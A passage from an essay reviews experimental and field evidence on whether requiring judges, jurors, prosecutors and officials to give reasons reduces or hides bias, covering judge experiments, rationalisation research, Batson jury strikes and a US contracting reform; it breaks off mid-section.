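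None of these writers requires a judge to report what caused the ruling. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), distinguished how a judge reaches a result from how the judge justifies it. A chemist can get an idea from a dream and still prove it in the laboratory. Similarly, a judge can decide against a company out of dislike for its lawyer, find a legal ground they sincerely accept only afterward, and still meet Schwartzman's standard.

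Appeal courts mostly examine the justification for a ruling. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Chenery* that they uphold correct judgments that rest on wrong reasons, and it made clear in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that litigants may not question judges about how they reached a decision. There is a good argument for this approach where the law allows only one answer, because any honest judge would have had to give that answer. The argument is much weaker for criminal sentences and other discretionary rulings, where a different motive could have led to a different and equally lawful result.

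Courts do look into why a judge ruled as he did when they suspect corruption. Thomas Maloney, a Chicago judge, took bribes to fix murder trials. William Bracy, who had paid him nothing, was sentenced to death after a trial before Maloney. Bracy argued that the judge was harsh towards defendants who had not bribed him in order to hide the favours he sold to others. Rulings made for that purpose could look proper in a transcript. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the Supreme Court let Bracy search for evidence of this motive, and five years later a federal appeals court overturned his death sentence but left his conviction in place.

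## Experiments with judges and jurors who must give reasons

William Bracy got the chance to investigate his judge's motives only because the judge had taken bribes. Experimenters can look for hidden motives in honest judges too, without questioning them. They give two groups of judges the same case, change one legally irrelevant fact for one group, and compare the rulings. If the rulings differ by more than chance would explain, the fact influenced at least some of the judges, whatever reasons they wrote. This works like a paired test, except that it compares two similar groups instead of two decisions by the same judge.

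### What 32 federal judges left out

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly rewritten version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one simple question of law. The researchers varied a weak precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant details that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. This produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw one.

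The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Yet none of the judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their written reasons, which discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

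If 16 judges saw each defendant, a 45-percentage-point gap is about seven judges. The experiment can't identify those seven, because nobody knows how a judge would have ruled on a version they did not see. It also can't distinguish judges who knowingly concealed their feelings about the defendant from judges who were unaware of them, so the omission could be pretext or sincere post hoc rationalization.

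Judges may also leave a respectable influence unmentioned. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of the experimental research, cites a study in which judges took precedent into account although their procedural rules forbade it.

With so few judges, the 45-point estimate is very imprecise. A rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere between 15 and 75 points, and small experiments with striking results tend to overstate them. The researchers could also have failed to detect the effect of precedent if it changed only two or three votes. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) later gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, having registered their plans in advance. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Both results can be right, because a car accident may arouse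 less feeling than the crimes tried by an international tribunal. But the larger study is a good reason not to treat 45 points as typical.

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, first confirmed that irrelevant facts could influence serving Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified their decisions. They found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize a biased decision. Frank had suspected the Georgia and Iowa courts of something similar in the drunk-driving cases.

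### Writing before deciding

Liu (2016) points out in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* that Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, when they could no longer change it. Liu wanted to know whether judges would be less biased if they wrote their reasons before deciding. In September 2016 he recruited 145 serving judges who were taking short courses at a judicial college in Hangzhou.

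In the case the judges read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She drove after them to get her bag back and knocked them down, killing one. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter. Some also read that the woman was a government official and that the 80,360 yuan in the bag was a bribe she had solicited that day, for which she would be tried separately. The bribe had no bearing on whether she could lawfully chase the robbers.

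Some judges decided immediately. Others first wrote down reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. Another group had to wait one minute before deciding.

| | Decided directly | Wrote reasons first | Waited a minute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence if the money was a bribe (years) | 2.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average sentence with no mention of a bribe (years) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
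| Convicted if the money was a bribe | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| Convicted with no mention of a bribe | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Judges' confidence in their decision | 72% | 64% | 66% |

The bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided directly, but only about four months when they wrote their reasons first. The reduction was large, but with 97 judges in the four groups concerned, it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, under which chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in 20. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, the article that grew out of this work, describes the reduction as significant. The verdicts are harder to interpret because none of the differences in conviction rates was statistically significant.

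Waiting a minute reduced the gap in sentences about as much as writing did. Judges who decided directly took about three and a half minutes, those who had to wait took nearly five, and those who wrote took a little over five. The writing may have helped mainly by slowing the judges down. If so, a compulsory pause would be a less burdensome remedy than a duty to give reasons. But the pause did not narrow the gap in convictions, so Liu treats this explanation as provisional.

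When Liu asked these judges how often their feelings about litigants influenced their real decisions, 73 percent of those who answered chose "never" or "only in extreme circumstances".

Liu also tested whether writing simply made judges ignore damaging facts. In a theft case, some judges learned that the defendant had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. This information added about a year to the sentence, whether the judges decided directly or wrote their reasons first.

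In the theft case, though, the judges had to explain only why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. They were slightly more confident than judges who wrote nothing (76 percent against 70), whereas those who had argued both sides of the robbery case were less confident. The rise could be chance, but the contrast resembles Koriat's finding that people become less overconfident when they have to think of reasons against their answer. Most legal duties require only the reasons for a decision. An examiner who refuses a disability claim does not have to write the best case for approving it, so the robbery experiment may make such duties look more effective than they are.

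### Writing first and writing afterwards

The judges who decided the robbery case directly wrote no reasons, so that experiment did not compare writing reasons before a decision with writing them after it. Liu had made that comparison four months earlier with 81 other judges. Their case concerned a poor man who was rushing his wife to hospital by motorcycle because her waters had broken. He hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost far more income than the motorcyclist could easily repay. Liu thought the law required full compensation, but expected sympathy to lead the judges to award less.

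Fourteen of the 44 judges who decided first and explained afterwards ordered full compensation (32 percent), compared with 24 of the 37 who explained first (65 percent). The average award was about 138,000 yuan in the first group and 183,000 in the second. Judges who explained first were also less confident in their decision (56 percent against 69 percent).

This is good evidence that the order matters, because both groups wrote reasons. It is weaker evidence that writing first reduces bias. Every judge read about the pregnant wife, so the experiment could not measure how much that detail influenced either group. Perhaps the judges who wrote first felt just as sorry for the couple but found it easier to write reasons for applying a rule than for making an exception.

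Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, studied this kind of conflict in four preregistered experiments on "hard cases", in which a formal rule pulls against what seems fair in the particular case. A summary of Katz's research on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making* page reports that written justification made decisions more formalistic and less dependent on notions of equity. (Katz and Zamir have since put similar conflicts to language models, in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).)

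Judges who follow rules more closely do not necessarily decide better. A judge who may lawfully reduce an award for hardship, but drops the idea because it is awkward to explain, makes the mistake Oldfather warned about. Mercier and Sperber's theory also predicts a shift towards whichever result is easiest to defend. That shift would help a claimant like the rug inspector if the agency's rules favoured the claim, but hurt if the claim depended on an examiner's discretion.

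Another of Liu's experiments shows that it can be hard to tell which decision is the careful one. Judges considered a case in which a businessman and his nephew, held by kidnappers, murdered an innocent person to save themselves. When Liu rewrote the legal arguments in more technical language, the share of judges who convicted fell from 27 of 39 to 19 of 43. He takes this as evidence that the judges relied more on deliberation and less on instinct, on the theory that careful thinkers will accept one death to prevent several. But an English court held in 1884 that necessity is no defence to murder, and Liu regards Chinese law on the point as unsettled.

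Such shifts may not require judges to give reasons. In a further experiment, Liu asked some judges a difficult question about a legal definition unrelated to their case. Those judges then decided the case somewhat differently from the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If such a question can put judges in a more legal frame of mind, some of the effect of writing reasons may have little to do with testing an argument.

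The effect of writing reasons may also depend on who writes them. In one experiment in Liu's 2018 article, judges delegated the writing, much as American judges delegate drafts to law clerks, and this reinforced the judges' biases. On that evidence, a court could publish full reasons but lose the benefit Liu found in writing them if its judges delegated the writing.

### A postal experiment in Sweden

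In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tried the two-sided exercise on a larger group. They wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and approached 738 lay judges, members of the public who decide cases alongside professionals. The questionnaire described a witness to a fight who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how much his record counted against his credibility. Some first had to write down reasons for and against counting it.

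Writing reasons made little difference. Among the professional judges, 7 of the 143 who wrote no reasons thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaged Tony T's credibility, while none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. More than three quarters of each group thought it irrelevant. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 percent probability that writing reasons had reduced the weight professionals gave to the conviction, and called this weak evidence. They saw no benefit among the 372 lay judges, where 63 percent of those who wrote no reasons and 61 percent of those who wrote reasons thought the conviction irrelevant.

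These judges showed so little bias that the exercise had little to correct. Replying was also voluntary, and the researchers excluded people who left the reasons blank. If they sent out similar numbers of both versions, professional judges were much less likely to complete the one that required reasons. Those who did complete it may have been more careful to begin with, which could by itself explain a difference this small. The missing replies resemble the deterred decisions in the invented benefits agency.

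### Jurors who explain their verdicts

Austria and Spain require jurors to give reasons. Spanish jurors answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the facts and briefly state which evidence persuaded them. In *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), psychologists and legal scholars tested similar procedures on American volunteers.

In the first experiment, 267 people read online about a maid suing her former employer for defamation. He had suggested to a potential new employer that she was a thief, but the missing jewellery later turned up in his house. The researchers named her Latoya Jackson in some versions and Jennifer Becker in others, to see whether her apparent race affected the result. Some participants only gave a verdict. Others also wrote down the support for each side, either before or after their verdict. The rest used a special verdict, answering four factual questions instead of choosing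 a winner. The maid won only if all four answers favoured her.

The researchers concluded that jurors reached comparable verdicts whether they wrote reasons before or after deciding. Compared with jurors who used the special verdict, the odds of finding for the maid were about 13 times as high among jurors who wrote nothing, 12 times as high among those who wrote afterwards, and 5 times as high among those who wrote first. Writing first may still have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect reliably.

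The maid's name made no difference to the verdict, so there was no racial bias for giving reasons to reduce. Many participants may not have registered her race, since 44 percent got it wrong when asked. Participants also reported very little emotion, which *Diverging Decisions?* suggests as one explanation for the contrast with Liu's judges, who dealt with theft and corruption.

The second experiment was more like a trial. According to the abstract, it had 292 participants, of whom the researchers analysed 220, in 49 juries. They listened to a 75-minute recorded trial, then deliberated over Zoom. Juries either gave an ordinary verdict or answered the four questions, with reasons and evidence for each answer. The employer won in 9 of the 22 juries that gave an ordinary verdict (41 percent) and in 25 of the 27 that answered questions (93 percent).

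The reasons probably explain little of this gap. Jurors who answered the four questions had already favoured the employer in the first experiment, when they gave no reasons, and they may not have realised that a single unfavourable answer would defeat the maid's claim. The percentages also exaggerate the difference, because ordinary verdicts had to be unanimous and eight of those juries deadlocked, while juries answering questions could decide by majority. Among juries that reached a verdict, the employer won 9 of 14 ordinary verdicts and 25 of 27 verdicts based on the questions.

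Jurors who answered the questions and gave reasons were more confident in their jury's verdict, but the judges in Liu's experiment became less confident when they argued both sides before deciding. The Zoom juries voted on each question before explaining the vote, which may have encouraged them to look for support for it rather than objections.

### Whether timing explains the different results

Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote respectable reasons for rulings that sympathy had influenced, while Liu's judges became less susceptible to dislike of a defendant when they wrote reasons. One plausible explanation is that writing reasons before a decision can reduce a bias, but writing them afterwards can only hide it. None of the experiments fully tests this.

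A proper test would vary both an irrelevant fact and whether people wrote before or after deciding. Spamann and Klöhn varied the fact, but all their judges wrote after deciding. Liu varied the fact in the robbery case but had nobody write after deciding, and in the motorcycle case he varied the order but not the fact. The first defamation experiment varied both, but its irrelevant fact had no effect. The claim that timing matters therefore rests mostly on the 81 judges in the motorcycle case. The claim that it matters because of bias requires combining experiments that used different cases in different countries.

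The missing experiment would need many judges. Suppose an irrelevant fact raises the conviction rate from 30 to 75 percent when judges write their reasons after deciding, and from 40 to 65 percent when they write them first. Writing first would then reduce the effect of the fact from 45 percentage points to 25. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction, a researcher would need about 170 judges in each of the four groups, or 680 in total. That is slightly more than the total number of professional judges Zenker and colleagues wrote to.

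In real cases, reasons can also be written after a decision is reached but before it is final. Justice Kennedy began his opinion in the school prayer case after the justices had voted, but he was still free to change his mind. A disability examiner who writes a refusal letter is in much the same position. Spamann and Klöhn's judges could not go back and change their decisions, while Liu's wrote their reasons before committing to a decision. A more realistic experiment would have judges record a provisional ruling, write their reasons for it, and then confirm or change it.

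These experiments used invented cases, so no one went to prison or lost money as a result. Engel explains that researchers do this partly because it may be unethical or politically impossible to assign real litigants to different procedures at random. The artificial setting could make writing reasons seem more or less effective than it is in court. Judges who spend four minutes on a case during a training course may be more impulsive than they are in court, which would leave more bias for writing to remove. But no appeal court would review their decisions, and Stiglitz found that reasons deterred abuse mainly when somebody reviewed them. Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and it made no detectable difference. However, students cannot overturn a ruling, and with only about 50 judges, Liu could have missed a modest effect.

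Results from volunteers may not carry over to judges either. The Swedish lay judges gave Tony T's conviction more weight than the professionals did. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Kahan and colleagues compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public and found both groups similarly divided on issues such as climate change and marijuana. According to Engel, those attitudes affected the public's decisions on legal questions but not the judges'. The mock jurors' results are therefore better evidence about juries than about how a duty to give reasons affects judges.

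## Experiments on how people justify biased choices

Psychologists have studied whether people can miss the real causes of their own choices, as some of Spamann and Klöhn's judges may have done.

### Whether people know why they chose

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct knowledge of why they did something. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 12 percent of shoppers chose the one on the far left and 40 percent chose the one on the far right. Shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked.

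Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. In several of their studies, people who had only read a description of the situation suggested the same causes as people who had been in it. If that is generally true, a decision letter mostly shows which reasons officials consider normal for that kind of decision.

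Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of inspection, so shoppers who denied choosing a pair for its position would have been partly right. They were still wrong about the knit, which was the same in every pair.

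In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps, a failure the researchers named choice blindness. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

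The same group later found the same effect with jams and teas, and in a survey about moral principles. They secretly reversed two of each person's survey answers, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they usually invent reasons for the choices they did make. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. Participants noticed 80 percent of the swaps after this help, compared with about a third without it. People therefore seem to retain some knowledge of how they decided for a while, but having them state only the grounds of a decision on a form does little to recover it.

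### Reasons that fit the preferred candidate

An employer comparing job applicants can cite real differences between them, which makes a biased choice much easier to explain than the choice between identical stockings, where shoppers had to imagine differences. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people justify biased choices in hiring and college admissions. The paper uses "casuistry" to mean clever but unsound reasoning that makes a choice based on race or gender look acceptable.

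Payne and Cameron, in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, describe a study of hiring for a construction job. Participants read several résumés, and two applicants stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers varied which of the two was a man and which was a woman. Most participants chose the man. When asked to justify their choice, participants generally cited education, but they cited experience when the woman was the more educated applicant.

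When asked to justify the choice, participants cited whichever qualification the male candidate had. Either reason would seem legitimate in a letter to the rejected applicant, since education and experience both matter to a construction firm. The bias appears only when the two versions of the experiment are compared, and an employer filling one post never has to make that comparison.

In later studies in the series, people who had made such choices also remembered the criteria less accurately. Payne and Cameron take this as a sign that people may be deceived by their own justifications. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that people's level of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. They also found that people were forming such justifications while still evaluating the candidates.

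This complicates the distinction between operative reasons and post hoc rationalization. Suppose a manager gives extra weight to experience because the male candidate has more of it. Experience then helps decide the outcome, and the man might lose the job if he had less. But the manager would have given experience less weight if the woman had had more of it, so the stated reason and gender are both operative. Liu's remedy of writing reasons before deciding could come too late here, because the manager has already seen which candidate has which qualifications.

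In 2005 experiments, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants rated the man and the woman as equally streetwise or equally educated, but they considered a quality more important for the job when the man had it. When participants in another experiment had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

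Later evidence makes the original bias look much less dependable. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the first police chief experiment with a much larger sample, combining it with material from a 2007 follow-up. This time men slightly favoured the woman, and women had no consistent preference. Of 194 other scientists, 184 had predicted that male participants would discriminate against her.

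Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed what the study was about. People who had taken part in similar research were more likely to favour the woman, which fits the second explanation. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift the criteria, but in her favour. That is some evidence that people adjust standards to suit a preference in either direction, although the sample as a whole showed no such shift.

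Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which participants fixed the criteria first, but they report a separate test of the same idea by Charles Ebersole. Participants judged two research methods used to compare day care with care at home. Some said which method they considered more valid before learning what studies using each method had found. The others judged the methods after seeing the results, and tended to reject whichever method had contradicted their existing beliefs about the two kinds of care. Committing to a method in advance removed that tendency.

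The evidence for fixing the criteria first is therefore stronger than the evidence for the particular bias it was meant to correct. Fixing them first would restrict an employer more than a duty to explain the choice afterwards, because an employer who has already ranked education above experience in writing can't easily reverse the order after seeing the applications. But a criterion chosen early may be a poor one, and applying it rigidly would exclude good candidates of a kind nobody had anticipated.

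### Lawyers' reasons for removing jurors

American trial lawyers can remove a limited number of potential jurors without explanation, but in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race. If the defence offers enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

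In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man from the jury pool for his long, unkempt hair and his beard. The Supreme Court held that a race-neutral reason does not have to be persuasive, or even plausible, to satisfy the duty to give one. The judge considers plausibility only when deciding whether the prosecutor is telling the truth.

Prosecutors have a tactical motive for such strikes even if they feel no hostility. Sommers (2015) reports that White mock jurors tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on White ones, and that Black mock jurors show the opposite pattern. A prosecutor who wants a conviction might therefore prefer White jurors when the defendant is Black, though *Batson* forbids acting on that preference.

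In 2007 Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton used the résumé design to test how well these strikes could be detected under *Batson*. They asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to act as the prosecutor of a Black man and use their one remaining strike on one of two potential jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an advertising executive who was sceptical of statistics. For half the participants the journalist was Black and the executive White, and for the other half the races were reversed.

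| | Removed when Black | Removed when White |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 77% | 53% |
| Advertising executive | 47% | 23% |

Few participants mentioned race when they explained the strike. Those who removed the journalist tended to cite the articles about the police, and those who removed the executive tended to cite the doubts about statistics. Participants gave each of these reasons more weight when it applied to the Black juror.

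A judge would struggle to tell whether race decided any one of these strikes. Of every 100 participants, 77 removed the Black journalist, but about 53 would have removed a White one too. Race therefore made the difference in at least 24 of the 77 strikes, or roughly three in ten. All 77 prosecutors could point to the same articles, so a judge would miss all the discrimination by accepting every explanation and be wrong about most of the strikes by rejecting them all.

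Court records show a similar pattern with real prosecutors. Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien studied 173 death penalty cases in North Carolina and found that prosecutors removed 53 percent of eligible Black jurors and 26 percent of the others. A large gap remained after they accounted for other differences, such as jurors' doubts about the death penalty. They could not account for everything a prosecutor sees in the courtroom, such as a juror's tone of voice, but demeanour would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain a gap that large.

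In 2020 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Elisabeth Semel, reviewed 683 California appeals decided between 2006 and 2018 that raised claims of discrimination in jury selection. Prosecutors had removed Black jurors in about 72 percent of the cases. In more than 40 percent of the cases, they cited jurors' demeanour, which is hard to check on appeal. The appeal courts found a violation in 18 cases, or 2.6 percent. These figures don't show how many of the prosecutors' reasons were false, because some of the appeals were surely weak.

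Prosecutors have also shared acceptable reasons for striking jurors. A 1990s training course in North Carolina gave them a one-page list headed "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which included body language and a lack of eye contact. In the earlier model's terms, the list reduces the effort of producing a defensible reason to almost nothing.

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) shows what it can take to defeat such a reason. Georgia prosecutors had removed every eligible Black juror from Timothy Foster's murder trial in 1987. They said one, aged 34, was too close in age to Foster, who was 19. But they had not objected to eight White jurors under 36, one of whom was 21 and served on the jury. Foster's lawyers later obtained the prosecution's file, in which someone had highlighted the names of the Black jurors in green. The Supreme Court ruled for Foster nearly 30 years after the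 trial. As in the census case, much of the evidence against the stated reason came from internal documents.

Washington State stopped requiring proof of intent in 2018. Under its General Rule 37, a judge must refuse a lawyer's strike of a juror if an objective observer who knows about unconscious bias "could view race or ethnicity as a factor". The rule also presumes that some common reasons are invalid, including distrust of the police and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. A lawyer who wants to cite a juror's demeanour must give notice, so that the judge or the other side can confirm the behaviour.

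California adopted a similar law for criminal trials from 2022. Its test is somewhat harder to meet, since it requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would see race or another protected characteristic as a factor. Judges may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave, much as *Chenery* requires when they review agency decisions.

These rules fit the experimental evidence better than *Batson* does, because a judge can block a strike without finding that the lawyer lied. But judges will also block some honest strikes. A prosecutor who would have removed the journalist regardless of race could be prevented from doing so when the journalist is Black.

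There is little evidence about the rule's effects. Washington's appeal courts have overturned convictions under the rule without finding that the prosecutor meant to discriminate, so the rule has changed the results of some cases. Those rulings don't show whether more Black jurors now serve, or whether lawyers have switched to reasons that the rule does not list. A good evaluation would compare strike rates by race before and after the change, but many courts don't keep usable records of jurors' race. Arizona avoided the problem of judging reasons by abolishing peremptory strikes in 2022.

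### When having to explain improves a judgment

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how people decided instead of whether it likes the result.

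When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it instead of thinking the question through. If they have already committed themselves when they learn of the duty to give reasons, they look for arguments to defend what they have done. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, students read the evidence from a murder case in different orders, and normally gave too much weight to whatever came first. The order did not affect students who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still affected those who learned this only after reading the evidence.

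Prosecutors who strike jurors meet few of these conditions. They know that the judge wants a race-neutral reason, and they usually explain a strike only after making it and hearing an objection. A disability examiner knows about the letter from the start, which should help. But if the examiner also knows that a supervisor wants fewer approvals, the safest course is to refuse the claim and justify the refusal well.

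Even accountability to the right audience may not reduce bias. Lerner and Tetlock warned that extra thought does not reduce a bias if people cannot think of a better way to approach the problem, and that accountability can make a bias worse when the biased option is easier to defend, as in Simonson's beer study.

Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, compared giving reasons with cost-benefit analysis, two procedures that US agencies use when they write regulations. Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on what a policy would achieve and subtracts what it would cost. They ran three online experiments on American adults, with a sample matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region.

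The largest experiment, with 4,679 Democrats and Republicans, concerned a highway bill. Researchers told some participants that their own party supported the bill and others that the opposing party did. Some had to explain their view in a few sentences before choosing. Others first calculated the bill's net benefit. They stated what they would pay to shorten a trip by half an hour, multiplied it by 10 billion trips, and subtracted the $15 billion cost. Anyone willing to pay more than $1.50 a trip should have found the bill worthwhile, whichever party supported it.

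Another experiment tested insensitivity to scale by asking about a crop insurance programme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. The third used a well-known puzzle about a disease, in which people take more risks when the outcomes are described as deaths than when the same outcomes are described as lives saved.

| | Without the procedure | Change from giving reasons | Change from cost-benefit analysis |
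|---|---|---|---|
| Extra support when one's own party backs the bill | 29.7 points | about 0 | −10.9 |
| Extra support for five times as many jobs | 0.2 points | +10.1 | +5.3 |
| Extra risk-taking when the wording mentions deaths | 28.3 points | −4.4 | −9.5 |

Giving reasons did not reduce partisanship. It seems to have made people pay more attention to the number of jobs, although that result fell just short of statistical significance until the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds. The smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. In the disease puzzle, cost-benefit analysis did little to reduce the effect of the wording unless people also gave reasons. The two together cut that effect roughly in half.

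Chen and Libgober suggest that partisans always had a vague but plausible reason available. Someone who dislikes the other party can call its highway bill wasteful without further thought. The calculation directed partisans' attention to results instead. People whose answers made no sense became less partisan by about the same amount, so correct arithmetic does not seem to have been necessary. Everyone did the calculation at some point, so the benefit came from doing it before choosing.

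The comparison was a weak test of reasons in one respect, because participants could write whatever they liked in their few sentences and no court would examine it. Chen and Libgober note an earlier study of an energy law, by Toby Bolsen and colleagues, in which the parties' endorsements had much less influence when people were urged to be even-handed and told they would have to justify their judgment. Regulators are also experts with more at stake than survey volunteers, so these effects may differ in size at agencies.

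In laboratory experiments by Stiglitz, participants played allocation games in which they had a duty to look after somebody else's interests but could serve their own instead. Having to give reasons made them more generous, and most of this effect came from review.

Participants in those games were tempted by money, and people who keep money they owe to someone else generally know they are doing so. They can therefore foresee that a reviewer will object, and decide against it. A partisan who thinks the other side's highway bill is wasteful, or a manager who thinks experience matters more this time, expects no objection and so has no reason to change the decision. Review should therefore deter self-dealing better than it corrects sincere bias, although neither Stiglitz nor Chen and Libgober tested the two side by side. Both problems occur together in real workplaces, including in the public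 procurement that Stiglitz later studied and the company pay decisions that Emilio Castilla examined.

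## Field evidence from reason requirements that were switched on or off

When a US agency wants to buy something without competitive bidding, an official must usually justify the choice in writing and get it approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* lists seven permitted grounds, such as urgency or the lack of any other capable supplier. Until 2011, officials did not have to do this for contracts in the 8(a) programme, which helps small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people or groups, including Native American tribes. Congress, apparently worried about the programme's growth and about corruption, ended the exemption for contracts worth more than $20 million, effective March 16, 2011. Officials could still award smaller contracts without bidding or a written justification.

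### A duty that began at $20 million

Stiglitz saw this change as a rare chance to compare officials who had to give reasons with officials who did not. The rules on when an agency could skip competition stayed the same. For firms owned by individuals, agencies had to invite bids on contracts above $4 million ($6.5 million in manufacturing) unless they could not reasonably expect two eligible offers. Tribal firms could still receive contracts of any size without competition. If officials began to behave differently in March 2011, the likely cause was having to give reasons.

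The duty to give reasons was not perfectly separate from the legal test for awarding a contract. A justification had to include findings that a contract awarded without competition was in the agency's best interest and that its cost was fair and reasonable. Officials had not previously needed a legal ground for hiring a tribal firm without competition, so for those awards the new paperwork came close to being a new test.

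Stiglitz analysed 2,461 new contracts, all above the $4 million or $6.5 million line, that agencies signed between January 2007 and September 2015. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the smaller contracts to estimate what would have happened to the larger ones without the duty. The equation is

*c* = α + τ + Γ*Z* + β₁*Reg* + β₂*Large* + ρ(*Reg* × *Large*) + ε.

*c* is 1 if the agency invited competing bids and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of contracts with competition. *Reg* is 1 for contracts signed after the duty took effect, and *Large* is 1 for contracts above $20 million. α is the share of small contracts that agencies put out to bid before the reform. β₂ is the difference in that share between large and small contracts before the reform, and β₁ is any change after March 2011 that affected both sizes. ρ is the effect of the duty, measured as the additional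 change among large contracts after the reform. τ adjusts for the year, Γ*Z* adjusts for features of the contract such as the agency that signed it, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

With invented numbers, and leaving out the adjustments, the calculation looks like this.

| Share of contracts with competing bids | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small contracts | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
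| Large contracts | 55% | 90% | +35 points |

In this example, α is 50, β₂ is 5 and β₁ is 10. If large contracts had followed the same trend as small ones, agencies would have put 65 percent of them out to bid. They put out 90 percent, so ρ is 25 points.

The real estimate was also 25 points in the simplest version. It rose to 35 after adjusting for year and agency, and was 31 after further adjustments for factors such as the state where the firm did the work. The range of uncertainty around the 35-point estimate is roughly 15 to 55 points. These estimates assume that large and small contracts would have followed the same trend without the reform. To test this, Stiglitz added a fake reform a year before the real one and found effects of between 0 and 7 points, none statistically significant.

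### Contracts that shrank to fit

The 2021 draft of the study also compared contracts just above $20 million with contracts just below it. Agencies were about 50 percentage points more likely to invite bids above the threshold, so the draft put the overall effect at 35 to 50 points. This comparison is valid only if officials do not choose which side of the threshold a contract falls on. Tests in the draft showed little sign that they did so after the reform, but the published abstract reports "sorting around the threshold by sophisticated entities".

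Sorting alone can create a large gap in competition at the line. Suppose officials plan 20 contracts just above the line and 20 just below, and intend to invite bids for half of each. To avoid the paperwork, they then shrink five of the ten uncompeted contracts above the line so that they fall just below it. Above the line, 10 of the remaining 15 contracts have competition (67 percent). Below it, 10 of 25 do (40 percent). The gap is 27 percentage points, although officials invited bids for no more contracts than they had planned.

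The draft's 50-point figure therefore deserves little weight. The published abstract gives no figure and states only that the duty "substantially increased" the probability of competition, so the comparison of large and small contracts is the better guide to the size of the effect. Sorting could distort that comparison too, but when Stiglitz left out contracts within $1 million of the line, the estimates changed by no more than a point. This check would exclude a $20.5 million contract trimmed to $19.9 million, but not a $30 million contract split in two.

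Stiglitz sees the sorting as further evidence that the duty mattered, since people don't usually rearrange contracts to escape a formality. That seems right, but it also means part of the response was to avoid the duty.

### Fewer large contracts, and different winners

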